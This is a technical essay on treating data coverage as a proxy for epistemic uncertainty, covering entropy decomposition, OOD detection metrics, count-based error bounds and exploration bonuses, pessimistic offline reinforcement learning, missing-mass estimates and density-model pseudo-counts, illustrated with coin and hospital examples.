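# Counting data coverage as a substitute for epistemic uncertainty

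## Data support, coverage and epistemic uncertainty

Data coverage, in machine learning, is the amount of training data relevant to a given input. Models tend to be more reliable where they have had many relevant examples, so many methods estimate coverage and treat the result as a measure of how uncertain the model's output is. The estimate usually informs a decision, such as whether software that classifies photographs of skin lesions should return a diagnosis, return nothing, or refer the case to a dermatologist. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that such a classifier, once in a clinic, may be given a photograph of a skin condition that its training set lacked, or one with no lesion at all. It will still output a probability for each of its diagnoses, so whoever sets the rule for referring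 cases needs a separate measure of whether the training data are adequate for that photograph.

### The basic terms

A bag of coins can illustrate these terms. A machine repeatedly takes a coin from the bag, flips it, records the coin and the result, and puts the coin back. It picks some coins far more often than others. Coin A has landed heads in five of its ten flips, and coin B in 500 of its 1,000. For either coin, the best prediction for the next flip is a 50% chance of heads.

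The *support* of the data is the set of inputs that the data-generating process can produce with non-zero probability. Here, that is every coin in the bag, including those the machine has not yet picked. *Coverage* is the amount of data recorded for a particular coin. Coin A has ten flips and coin B has 1,000. Coin C has never been flipped, so it has no coverage, but it is still in the support because it is in the bag.

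An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and *in-distribution* otherwise. A coin from another bag is OOD. In practice, though, nobody can tell which distribution an input came from by looking at the input alone. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the test photographs were brightened, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. These results don't establish the brightness at which the photographs become OOD, so whoever builds the benchmark has to choose it. The boundary is clearer when the input belongs to a class that the model has no label for, because any answer the model can give is then wrong.

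*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so it remains even when the true relationship between input and outcome is known. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing that relationship, and the right further evidence could remove it, although Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the common practice of equating "epistemic" with "reducible". A coin's bias is still in doubt after a handful of flips and hardly in doubt after a thousand, but the next flip is as random as ever. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that exact knowledge of the probabilities at an input leaves no epistemic uncertainty there, even if several outcomes remain possible.

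Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is described. A camera that measured the speed and spin of each coin toss might make part of the randomness predictable, but a model that used speed and spin would need many more flips than a model with one number per coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, say that extra measurements generally tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty. They also concede that the distinction may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. It matters more when the decision can wait or be passed to someone else. If two skin conditions look identical in photographs, more training photographs will not help tell them apart, but a biopsy might. If a condition is only rare in the training set, referring the case to a dermatologist who has seen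 it before may be enough.

### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which measures in bits how open an outcome is. A flip with probability p of heads has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the result is certain. Write x for the input, y for the outcome, D for the training data and θ for whatever the model has to learn, which for a coin is its bias. Then

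$$H[p(y\mid x,D)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big] \;+\; I(y;\theta\mid x,D).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the prediction after averaging over every value of θ that the data leave plausible. The next term, the expected conditional entropy, represents aleatoric uncertainty. It is the average, over the plausible values of θ, of how uncertain the outcome would be if that value were the true one. The last term, the mutual information between y and θ, represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the amount by which learning θ would reduce uncertainty about y on average. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes it as large when the plausible hypotheses give different predictions and zero when they all agree. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*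 (2026), the decomposition is standard in active learning (choosing which examples to label next), selective prediction (letting a model abstain) and OOD detection.

We can calculate the terms exactly for the coins. In the first three rows below, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before any flips. The fourth row is for a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

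| Coin | Total (bits) | Expected conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: no flips | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| A: 5 heads in 10 flips | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| B: 500 heads in 1,000 flips | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| Trick coin: no flips | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 1 bit in every row, so the predicted probability alone cannot distinguish a well-studied fair coin from one that nobody has flipped, but the mutual information can. Coin B has a hundred times as many flips as coin A, and its mutual information is about one-eightieth as large. In this setting a count is a good substitute for epistemic uncertainty, and much of the appeal of coverage estimates comes from cases like it.

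Mutual information reaches its maximum for the trick coin, about which we know a great deal, but is only 0.28 bits for coin C, whose bias is completely unknown. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) counts this oddity against the measure. The result is less strange if mutual information is read narrowly, as how much learning θ would improve the prediction of the next flip, but then it is not a general measure of ignorance.

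*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) cautions that, with finite data, the epistemic and aleatoric terms only estimate what further data would and would not remove, and that these estimates can be far off. If coin A is in fact fair, for example, further flips will leave the total at 1 bit, and the 0.06 bits that looked removable will be counted as aleatoric.

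### Three questions behind one number

Grünefeld and colleagues interpret a fall in a language model's epistemic uncertainty as movement towards regions it encountered in training. This interpretation is natural, but it combines three things that can vary separately: how much data lies near the input, how far the data determine the answer, and how safe it is to act on the answer.

Ten flips are a modest amount of data for an ordinary coin, but a single flip is enough to determine the trick coin's bias. If the mint guarantees that all coins in the bag have the same bias, the 1,000 flips of coin B also determine the answer for coin C, which has no flips of its own. The guarantee leaves each coin's count unchanged and changes only what one may assume about how inputs relate to outcomes.

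Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same idea with points on a plane, where the model has to find a rectangle that contains the positive examples. If the sides of the rectangle must be parallel to the axes, a few training points determine the labels of two out of three new points. If the rectangle may tilt, the same training points determine none of the three labels, even though the new points are no farther from the data.

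Even a large dataset does not help if it lies in the wrong place. Young constructs a problem with two regions in which all the training data fall in one, and the labels there are fair coin flips unrelated to the labels in the other. Unlimited data from the first region leave uncertainty about the second unchanged, while one observation in the second removes it. By contrast, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier whose parameters become certain given unlimited in-distribution data, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist. The two results are compatible because they rest on different sets of hypotheses. Young's set contains an unknown that matters only outside the support of the training data, so the uncertainty remains. An ordinary classifier's set may contain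 no such unknown, and its computed epistemic uncertainty can then be zero where it has no data.

Whether to act also depends on what is at stake. Bickford Smith and colleagues build this into their definition of uncertainty, which is the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve given present beliefs. This equals the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is a logarithmic score for probabilities. An even-money bet on the next flip is equally attractive for coins A and B, even though coin A has 990 fewer recorded flips. Those missing flips make a large difference to a bet that loses if more than 60 of the next 100 flips land heads. On the table's assumptions, the chance of losing that bet is about 25% with coin A and about 2% with coin B.

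Safety also depends on whether the model's answer is right, and a model can be wrong even on inputs close to its training data. Guérin and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the training distribution from inputs that the model gets wrong. A monitor that flags only unfamiliar photographs will miss the model's errors on familiar ones and discard its correct answers on unfamiliar ones.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) assigns separate checks to separate monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the conditions that the designers specified. Another compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with their ranges in the training images, which is a simple coverage estimate. A third inspects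 the network's internal features for signs of an error. The paper evaluates all three by the safety they add, the hazard that remains and the availability lost to needless rejections. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in the original training set satisfied the specified landing geometry, so an image's presence in that set did not show that it belonged to the system's intended use.

A coverage estimate directly measures only how much data lies near the input, which depends on a choice of what counts as similar. Inferring how well the data determine the answer requires further assumptions about noise and about how outcomes vary between inputs. Deciding whether to act also requires weighing the consequences of error and delay.

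### How researchers score a detector

Most tests of coverage estimates use OOD detection. The method scores each input, with higher scores for more unusual inputs, and researchers check how well the scores separate held-out in-distribution inputs from those of another source. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and chance gives 95%.

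Suppose a detector gives twenty in-distribution photographs the scores 1 to 20, and five OOD photographs the scores 14.5, 16.5, 17.5, 18.5 and 25.5. If each OOD photograph is paired with each in-distribution one, the OOD photograph has the higher score in 14 + 16 + 17 + 18 + 20 = 85 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Accepting 95% of the in-distribution photographs means accepting scores up to 19. Four of the five OOD photographs also score below 19, so the FPR@95 is 80%. Suppose a second detector gives the in-distribution photographs the same scores, but gives one OOD photograph 1.5 and the other four 25. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.81, but its FPR@95 is only 20%. The lesion classifier has to run at a fixed threshold, so the detector with the lower AUROC is the better choice for it.

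Real detectors show the same gap between ranking and rejection. In a test on synthetic graphs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a detector with an AUROC of 61.1% accepted 91.6% of the OOD inputs. The choice of OOD data matters at least as much. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set the threshold of a detector for a network trained on CIFAR-10 so that it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The detector then missed 4.3% of the images from one outside collection, 11.4% from a second and 50.9% from a third, which consists of house numbers. A clinic cannot adjust its threshold for each kind of OOD input, because it does not know which kind will come next.

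Papers also define FPR@95 differently. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, sets the threshold on the in-distribution data, as above. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets it to catch 95% of the anomalous inputs and reports the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged. Under that definition, the first detector in the example scores 30% instead of 80%. Neither version of FPR@95 measures whether the model's answers were correct, and neither does AUROC.

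### Other meanings of coverage, and the main estimators

"Coverage" has two other established meanings that can be confused with data coverage. In statistics, a method that outputs a range of possible answers has 95% coverage if the range contains the true answer 95% of the time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish coverage that holds on average over all inputs from coverage that holds at each input. A method can achieve the average and still fail badly on a rare kind of input, where data are thin. In work on generative models, mode coverage is the extent to which a model's output includes all the distinct kinds of example in its training data, such as every breed in a collection of dog photographs. Unlike data coverage, it is a property of the model's output rather than of its training data.

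Five families of methods estimate data coverage or something close to it. Exact counts record how many times an input, or a combination of state and action, occurs in the data. Pseudo-counts are numbers that a model computes for use in place of exact counts when exact repeats are rare or absent. Density models assign a probability or probability density to every possible input, and users treat a low value as a sign of thin coverage. Distance methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in feature space, after a neural network has converted each of them into a list of numbers. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the predictions of several models that learned the same task from different random starting points. Random network distillation, a related method that takes less computation, trains one network to copy a fixed random network and uses the copying error as a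 measure of novelty.

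## Exact counts and what they guarantee

An exact count is most informative when the problem is a table of separate cells. Each cell is one input, or one combination of state and action, and its data carry no information about the other cells. The bag of coins is such a table if each coin may have any bias. In such a table, the number of outcomes in a cell directly limits the likely error in its estimated average.

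### From a count to an error bound

Suppose a cell contains n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, with true mean μ and observed mean μ̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two means differ by t or more:

$$P\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

To prove it, consider first the chance that μ̂ is too high by at least t. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality limits this chance to e^(−λnt) times a product of n expectations, one per outcome. Each expectation is at most e^(λ²/8), because the outcomes lie in an interval of length 1. The resulting bound, e^(nλ²/8 − λnt), is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). The same argument works for a μ̂ that is too low, which accounts for the factor of two. Setting the right side equal to δ, the acceptable probability of error, and solving for t gives the half-width of a confidence interval:

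$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Coin A's ten flips give a half-width of about 0.43, so its five heads are compatible with any bias from 0.07 to 0.93. Coin B's 1,000 flips give a half-width of about 0.043 and a range from 0.457 to 0.543. A hundred times as much data makes the interval ten times narrower. The number of heads moves the centre of the interval, but the width depends only on the count of flips.

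The 95% applies to one cell at a time. In a large table some intervals will miss, so a method that needs all K intervals to hold at once has to divide δ by K. The intervals widen slowly as K grows, because δ enters only through a logarithm. With 1,000 cells, the half-widths grow from 0.43 to 0.73 and from 0.043 to 0.073.

The range of the outcomes matters more. If a loss can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, the half-width after 1,000 samples is 43. Variance also matters, but Hoeffding's inequality ignores it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the bound conservative when outcomes vary much less than their range allows. They also give the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance. For a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, it gives a half-width of about 0.010 instead of 0.043. Two cells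 with equal counts can therefore differ in uncertainty even in a perfect table.

### Adding the half-width to explore

A learner that collects its own data can use the half-width to decide what to try next. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, or arms, and receives a random reward. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm chooses the arm with the highest value of

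$$\hat r(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(T^2/\delta)}{N(a)}},$$

where r̂(a) is the arm's average reward so far, N(a) is its count and T is the total number of rounds. The second term is the exploration bonus. Its constant differs from Hoeffding's because Chen and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with variance one, and T² allows for the learner checking its intervals in every round. An untried arm has an infinite bonus, so the algorithm tries every arm once.

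UCB chooses an arm either because its average reward is high, so choosing it earns a good reward, or because its count is low, so choosing it shrinks its bonus. If an arm's true mean is Δ below the best arm's, UCB almost never chooses it again once its count exceeds 8 ln(T²/δ)/Δ². For a gap of 0.5, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that is about 685 tries. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Chen and colleagues prove that UCB's expected regret with A arms is at most 8√(AT ln(T²/δ)), so the average loss per round approaches zero as T grows.

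Most problems in reinforcement learning also have states. An action brings a reward and moves the learner to a new state, with probabilities that it has to estimate. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a family of algorithms for this setting. One of them, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), computes the value of each state-action pair from

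$$Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

Here r̂ and P̂ are the average reward and the transition frequencies in the data, γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and β sets the size of the bonus. Each value includes the values of the states that follow, so a bonus in a distant, rarely visited state raises the value of every action that leads towards it. The learner will therefore cross familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one.

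MBIE-EB has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) describes this as a high-probability bound on the number of time steps at which an algorithm is not near-optimal. For MBIE-EB, the bound grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. It does not limit when the poor steps occur or how bad they are, and a count-based bonus by design sends the learner to the cells it has visited least. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot assign patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges.

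A later algorithm, UCB-VI, replaces MBIE-EB's fixed multiplier β with one based on the observed variance. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, its regret is of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH³, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the lowest regret any algorithm can achieve, but it dominates only once K exceeds about S³AH³, which is 32 billion episodes for 100 states, four actions and 20 steps. Chen and colleagues report that more recent algorithms have removed this requirement. The lowest achievable regret still grows with SA, the number of cells in the table.

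### Subtracting it when the data are fixed

A learner that has only past records cannot test unfamiliar actions. If it picks the action with the best average reward, it will tend to pick one that was lucky in a small sample. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with one arm that always gives a reward of 1/2 and others that give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If the records contain ten of these inferior arms, each tried once, there is a 94% chance that at least one has an average reward of 1, and more records of the reliable arm do not reduce that chance.

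Their remedy is to choose the arm with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\hat r(a)-b(a),\qquad b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

The penalty is Hoeffding's half-width with δ divided among the A arms. Suppose 990 of 1,000 records belong to the reliable arm and the other ten arms have one record each. With δ = 0.05, the reliable arm scores 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44, and an arm whose only record is a lucky payout of 1 scores 1 − 1.74 = −0.74.

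The proof of the guarantee is short. Call the best arm a* and the chosen arm â, and suppose that every interval contains its true mean r(a). Then

$$r(a^\star)\;\le\;\hat r(a^\star)+b(a^\star)\;=\;\big[\hat r(a^\star)-b(a^\star)\big]+2b(a^\star)\;\le\;\big[\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\big]+2b(a^\star)\;\le\;r(\hat a)+2b(a^\star).$$

The middle inequality holds because â has the highest score. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best arm, however few records the other arms have.

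With states as well as actions, the data have to cover every cell that a good policy visits. The *concentrability coefficient* measures how well they do so:

$$C^\star=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\star(s,a)}{d^{\,b}(s,a)}.$$

C* is the largest ratio, across all cells, of the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in a cell to the probability that a record comes from that cell. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a cell that supplies 1% of the records, C* is at least 10. Its minimum is 1, when the data follow the best policy exactly. In a bandit with A arms, C* is one divided by the best arm's share of the data. For this case, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the number of records N is at least 8C* ln(1/δ), the loss is at most 2√(C* ln(2A/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

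Pessimistic value iteration extends the method to problems with states. Like MBIE-EB, it computes the value of each state-action pair from the values of the states that follow, but it subtracts the penalty instead of adding a bonus. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that about SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) records are enough to come within ε of the best policy, and that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The earlier analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues had (1 − γ)⁵ in the denominator, which at γ = 0.99 means 10,000 times as many records. Li, Shi and colleagues improved on it by using the variance in the penalty and reusing all the records at every iteration.

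The algorithm does not need C* as an input, and its user usually cannot calculate C* because it depends on the best policy. The penalized value gives a lower bound on the chosen policy's performance, but it does not measure how much better another policy might be. If the best policy uses a cell that can never appear in the data, C* is infinite, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

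Pessimism's success also depends partly on who collected the data. When the best arm supplies more than half of the records, Rashidinejad and colleagues find that it is better to ignore the rewards and copy the most frequent choice. The error of that rule shrinks exponentially with N, while the bound for LCB shrinks only as 1/√N. A high count is then evidence that the people who made the records chose well, which is separate from how precise the estimate is. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that, over all bandit problems, the worst case for picking the arm with the best average is about as good as the worst case for LCB. Pessimism has an advantage on the narrower set of problems in which the data cover a good action well.

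Liu finds that count-based pessimism has an advantage under the objective used to fine-tune language models, which rewards good outcomes but penalizes the model for departing from a reference policy. In a finite table, a method that uses its estimates without correction can lose a constant fraction of the maximum value if the penalty for departing is small and the data contain many rarely seen actions. A count-based penalty prevents this loss. Pessimistic methods that use neural networks have to replace the exact count with some other estimate.

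### How much probability lies in unseen cells

Hoeffding's inequality gives no limit for an empty cell, but the counts in the other cells let us estimate the total probability of all the empty cells, known as the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of cells with exactly one observation divided by the sample size.

Suppose the machine has picked 1,000 coins from the bag, with replacement, and 120 of them turned up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next pick will be a coin it has not seen before is then 120/1,000, or 12%. This works because a pick chosen at random from the 1,000 has a 12% chance of being one of those 120 coins, which are the only ones that do not appear among the other 999 picks. On average, the estimate equals the true missing mass for a sample with one pick fewer.

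The estimate does not determine the probability of any particular unseen coin. For example, two different bags would both give about 120 single sightings. One contains about 330 rare coins, each with a probability of one in a thousand, and about 120 of them remain unseen. The other contains about 120,000 rare coins, each with a probability of one in a million, and nearly all remain unseen. The missing mass is about 12% in both bags, but each unseen coin is a thousand times more likely to be drawn in the first.

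The estimate also can't show whether a particular coin came from the bag or predict how it will land. It relies on future picks coming from the same distribution as past ones, so it can't be used to detect that someone has swapped the bag.

The total probability of unseen states, called the missing mass, can still be useful. When the data come from an expert who always takes the best action, and actions do not affect later states, Rashidinejad and colleagues find that the remaining error is of order S/N, where S is the number of states and N is the number of samples. They attribute this error to states absent from the data. After N independent samples, the expected missing mass is at most S/(2.72N). For 1,000 states and 10,000 samples, that is less than 4%, so a policy that fails in every unseen state would still do well on average. Bounds on how often language models hallucinate also depend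 on the missing mass.

### Low counts where structure settles the answer

Suppose the outcome y is a straight-line function of an input x, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Someone measures y 100 times at x = 0 and 100 times at x = 1, and fits a line. There are no measurements at x = 0.5 or x = 10, so both have a count of zero. The error of the fitted line is easy to calculate.

| Input | Count | Standard error of the fitted line |
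|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 100 | 0.10σ |
| x = 1 | 100 | 0.10σ |
| x = 0.5 | 0 | 0.07σ |
| x = 10 | 0 | 1.35σ |

The line is more precise at x = 0.5, where there are no measurements, than at either measured point, because all 200 measurements contribute to the estimate there. At x = 10, the count is also zero, but the error is 19 times as large as at x = 0.5.

If x is a list of features and the rows of X are the training inputs, the standard error of a linear fit at x is σ√(xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x). In a table, each cell has its own feature, and the formula reduces to σ/√n, where n is the cell's count. Counting is thus the special case in which nothing learned in one cell applies to another. Steier reports that when rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the number of episodes needed is of order d³H⁴/ε², which does not depend on the number of cells. For a table with SA cells, it is of order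 SAH³/ε².

Arithmetic is a more extreme case. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table of counts from a billion worked sums would contain zeros for all but about one pair in 80 billion. The rule for adding digits and carrying gives the right answer for every pair. The zeros are irrelevant if a model has learned that rule but accurately describe its ignorance if it has memorized the examples, and we cannot tell from the counts which it has done.

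Steier warns that guarantees based on an assumed linear structure can produce misleading confidence when applied to arbitrary features from a deep network, and suggests checking whether errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps.

### High counts that hide a variable

The guarantees for pessimism assume that the outcome depends only on the cell and chance. Chen and colleagues make this assumption in their model of the data, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The assumption fails when a cell combines cases that differ in something the table does not record.

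Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 patients, half of whom took drug A and half drug B. The records omit how severe each patient's illness was, but the doctors knew, and they gave drug B mostly to severe cases.

| | Mild cases: share, recovery | Severe cases: share, recovery | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80%, 85% | 20%, 10% | 70% |
| Drug B | 20%, 90% | 80%, 20% | 34% |

Drug B is better for both groups, but its overall recovery rate is less than half of drug A's. With 10,000 patients per drug, the Hoeffding interval's half-width is only 1.4 percentage points, so a pessimistic method recommends drug A with high confidence. More records of the same kind would only strengthen that recommendation.

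The 70% figure for drug A is also a poor guide to individual patients, since a severe case has only a 10% chance of recovery on the drug. If severe cases rise to 80% of the hospital's patients and it gives every patient drug A, its recovery rate will fall to 25%, far outside the interval. Recording severity would correct all three errors.

A count can also be too high because the outcomes are not independent. A thousand frames from one video, for example, may show the same car on the same stretch of road. If every pair of outcomes in a cell has a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 outcomes determine the average about as precisely as ten independent ones. The half-width should then be close to coin A's 0.43, rather than the 0.043 calculated from the full count.

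| Assumption behind the count | Example of failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cells carry no information about each other | Straight line, addition | Uncertainty too high |
| All cases in a cell have the same chances | Mild and severe illness | Uncertainty too low |
| Outcomes are independent | Frames of one video | Uncertainty too low |
| Conditions stay the same after recording | More severe cases arrive | Uncertainty too low |

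When cells share information, Hoeffding's interval remains valid but is wider than necessary, so a learner explores more than it needs to or rejects actions that would have been fine. When any of the other three assumptions fails, the interval can be invalid, and there is no way to tell from the count.

### Why most counts are zero or one

Adding features to a table multiplies the number of cells. Take 10,000 records with 100 independent yes/no features, each of which is "no" 90% of the time. Two records agree on a given feature with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all 100 with probability 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about 2.4 in a billion. The records form about 50 million pairs, so the expected number of identical pairs is 0.12. Most likely, every record has a count of one and every other possible input has a count of zero.

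Exact counts work far worse for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. The training set has 50,000. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so plausible images are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but exact repeats are still rare unless someone has copied a file.

At a count of one, Hoeffding's half-width is 1.36, wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future inputs that will be new is close to 100%. This is correct, but it does not help to tell a familiar kind of input from a strange one.

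Merging cells raises the counts. If we keep only ten of the table's 100 features, it has 1,024 cells. The largest, with "no" for all ten, holds about 3,500 of the 10,000 records. Those records still differ in the other 90 features, any of which could matter as much as illness severity did in the hospital's records.

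## Pseudo-counts for inputs that never repeat

A hash function merges cells by a fixed rule, so nobody has to choose by hand which differences between inputs to ignore. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) multiply the numbers that describe a state by a random matrix with k rows and keep only the signs of the k results. States with similar descriptions tend to produce the same signs, and a smaller k merges more states. The agent (the program learning to act) counts how often each pattern of signs occurs.

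Tang and colleagues used these counts for exploration bonuses in six Atari video games, with three ways of describing the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely earns a reward, the agent averaged 0 points with raw pixels, 75 with features learned by a neural network, and 238 with hand-designed features. In Solaris, the agent scored 4,467 with the learned features but 1,201 with the hand-designed ones, less than the 2,758 it scored with no bonus. The counting rule was the same each time, but the description of the screen affected which states the hash counted as the same.

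### Deriving a count from a density model

A pseudo-count comes from a density model instead of fixed groups. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) derive it from how much the probability the model assigns to a state rises after the model trains on that state once more.

Let ρ be the state's probability before this extra step and ρ′ its probability afterwards. In a table of exact counts, a state that accounts for N of n observations has ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues require the same equations to hold for any density model, with two unknowns in place of N and n, the pseudo-count N̂ and its total n̂:

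$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second gives ρ′(N̂/ρ + 1) = N̂ + 1, and solving for N̂ gives

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If a state occurred once in 100 observations, an exact table has ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 2/101, and the formula returns N̂ = 1. If it occurred ten times, the table has ρ = 0.1 and ρ′ = 11/101, and the formula returns N̂ = 10. One more visit raises ρ by a smaller proportion when the state has occurred more often.

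The formula becomes useful when the model generalizes. Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three yes/no features, in which the agent has seen the combination (0, 1, 0) three times and nothing else. Their model estimates the probability of each feature separately and multiplies the results. Applying the formula to it gives these pseudo-counts:

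| Combination | True count | ρ | ρ′ | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 |

The exact count is the same for the last two combinations, but the pseudo-count is higher for (1, 1, 0), which shares two features with the data, than for (1, 0, 1), which shares none.

The same kind of model can also give a high pseudo-count to a combination that never appears in the data. Suppose a hospital has 100 records, 50 of adults who took a full dose of a drug and 50 of children who took a half dose. A model that treats age and dose as independent multiplies the share of children by the share of full doses, so it gives a child on a full dose a probability of 0.25, even though the records contain no such child. The pseudo-count is 37, the same as for an adult on a full dose.

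### Conditions on the density model

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) lists three conditions for the formula to work. One is that the model's probabilities must be normalized, meaning they add up to 1. Otherwise a state's score could rise only because every score had risen. This condition rules out many powerful models.

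The model must also be *learning-positive*, which means that training on a state never lowers that state's probability. If ρ′ is below ρ, the pseudo-count is negative, and if the two are equal, it is infinite.

Finally, the model must update exactly once per visit. In the example where the state occurred once in 100, if the model trained on the state twice before ρ′ was measured, ρ′ would be 3/102 and the pseudo-count would be 0.5 instead of 1. Neural networks usually train on random batches of stored examples and often use each example many times.

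A model with correct probabilities can still give a wrong pseudo-count, because the formula also depends on how fast the model learns. Bellemare and colleagues consider a model that, after the nth observation, moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the state just observed. With α = 1/n, the pseudo-counts are exact. With α = 1/n^(2/3), the probabilities still converge to the right values, but each new observation changes them too much. For a state that makes up 1% of a million observations, the pseudo-count is about 100, while the true count is 10,000.

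For images, ρ and ρ′ are usually so small that it is easier to work with their logarithms. The *prediction gain* is PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ, and when ρ′ is small,

$$\hat N\approx\frac{1}{e^{\mathrm{PG}}-1}.$$

In the example with one occurrence in 100, the prediction gain is 0.683 and the approximation gives 1.02. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a suitable mixture of learning-positive models, the prediction gain is at least as large as the information gain. The information gain measures how much the observation changes the weights on the models in the mixture. Neither gain exceeds 1/√N̂. Bellemare and colleagues use 1/√N̂ as the bonus, as MBIE-EB does with exact counts. They cite a result by Kolter and Ng that a bonus no larger than a constant times 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal exploration, even in the tabular setting.

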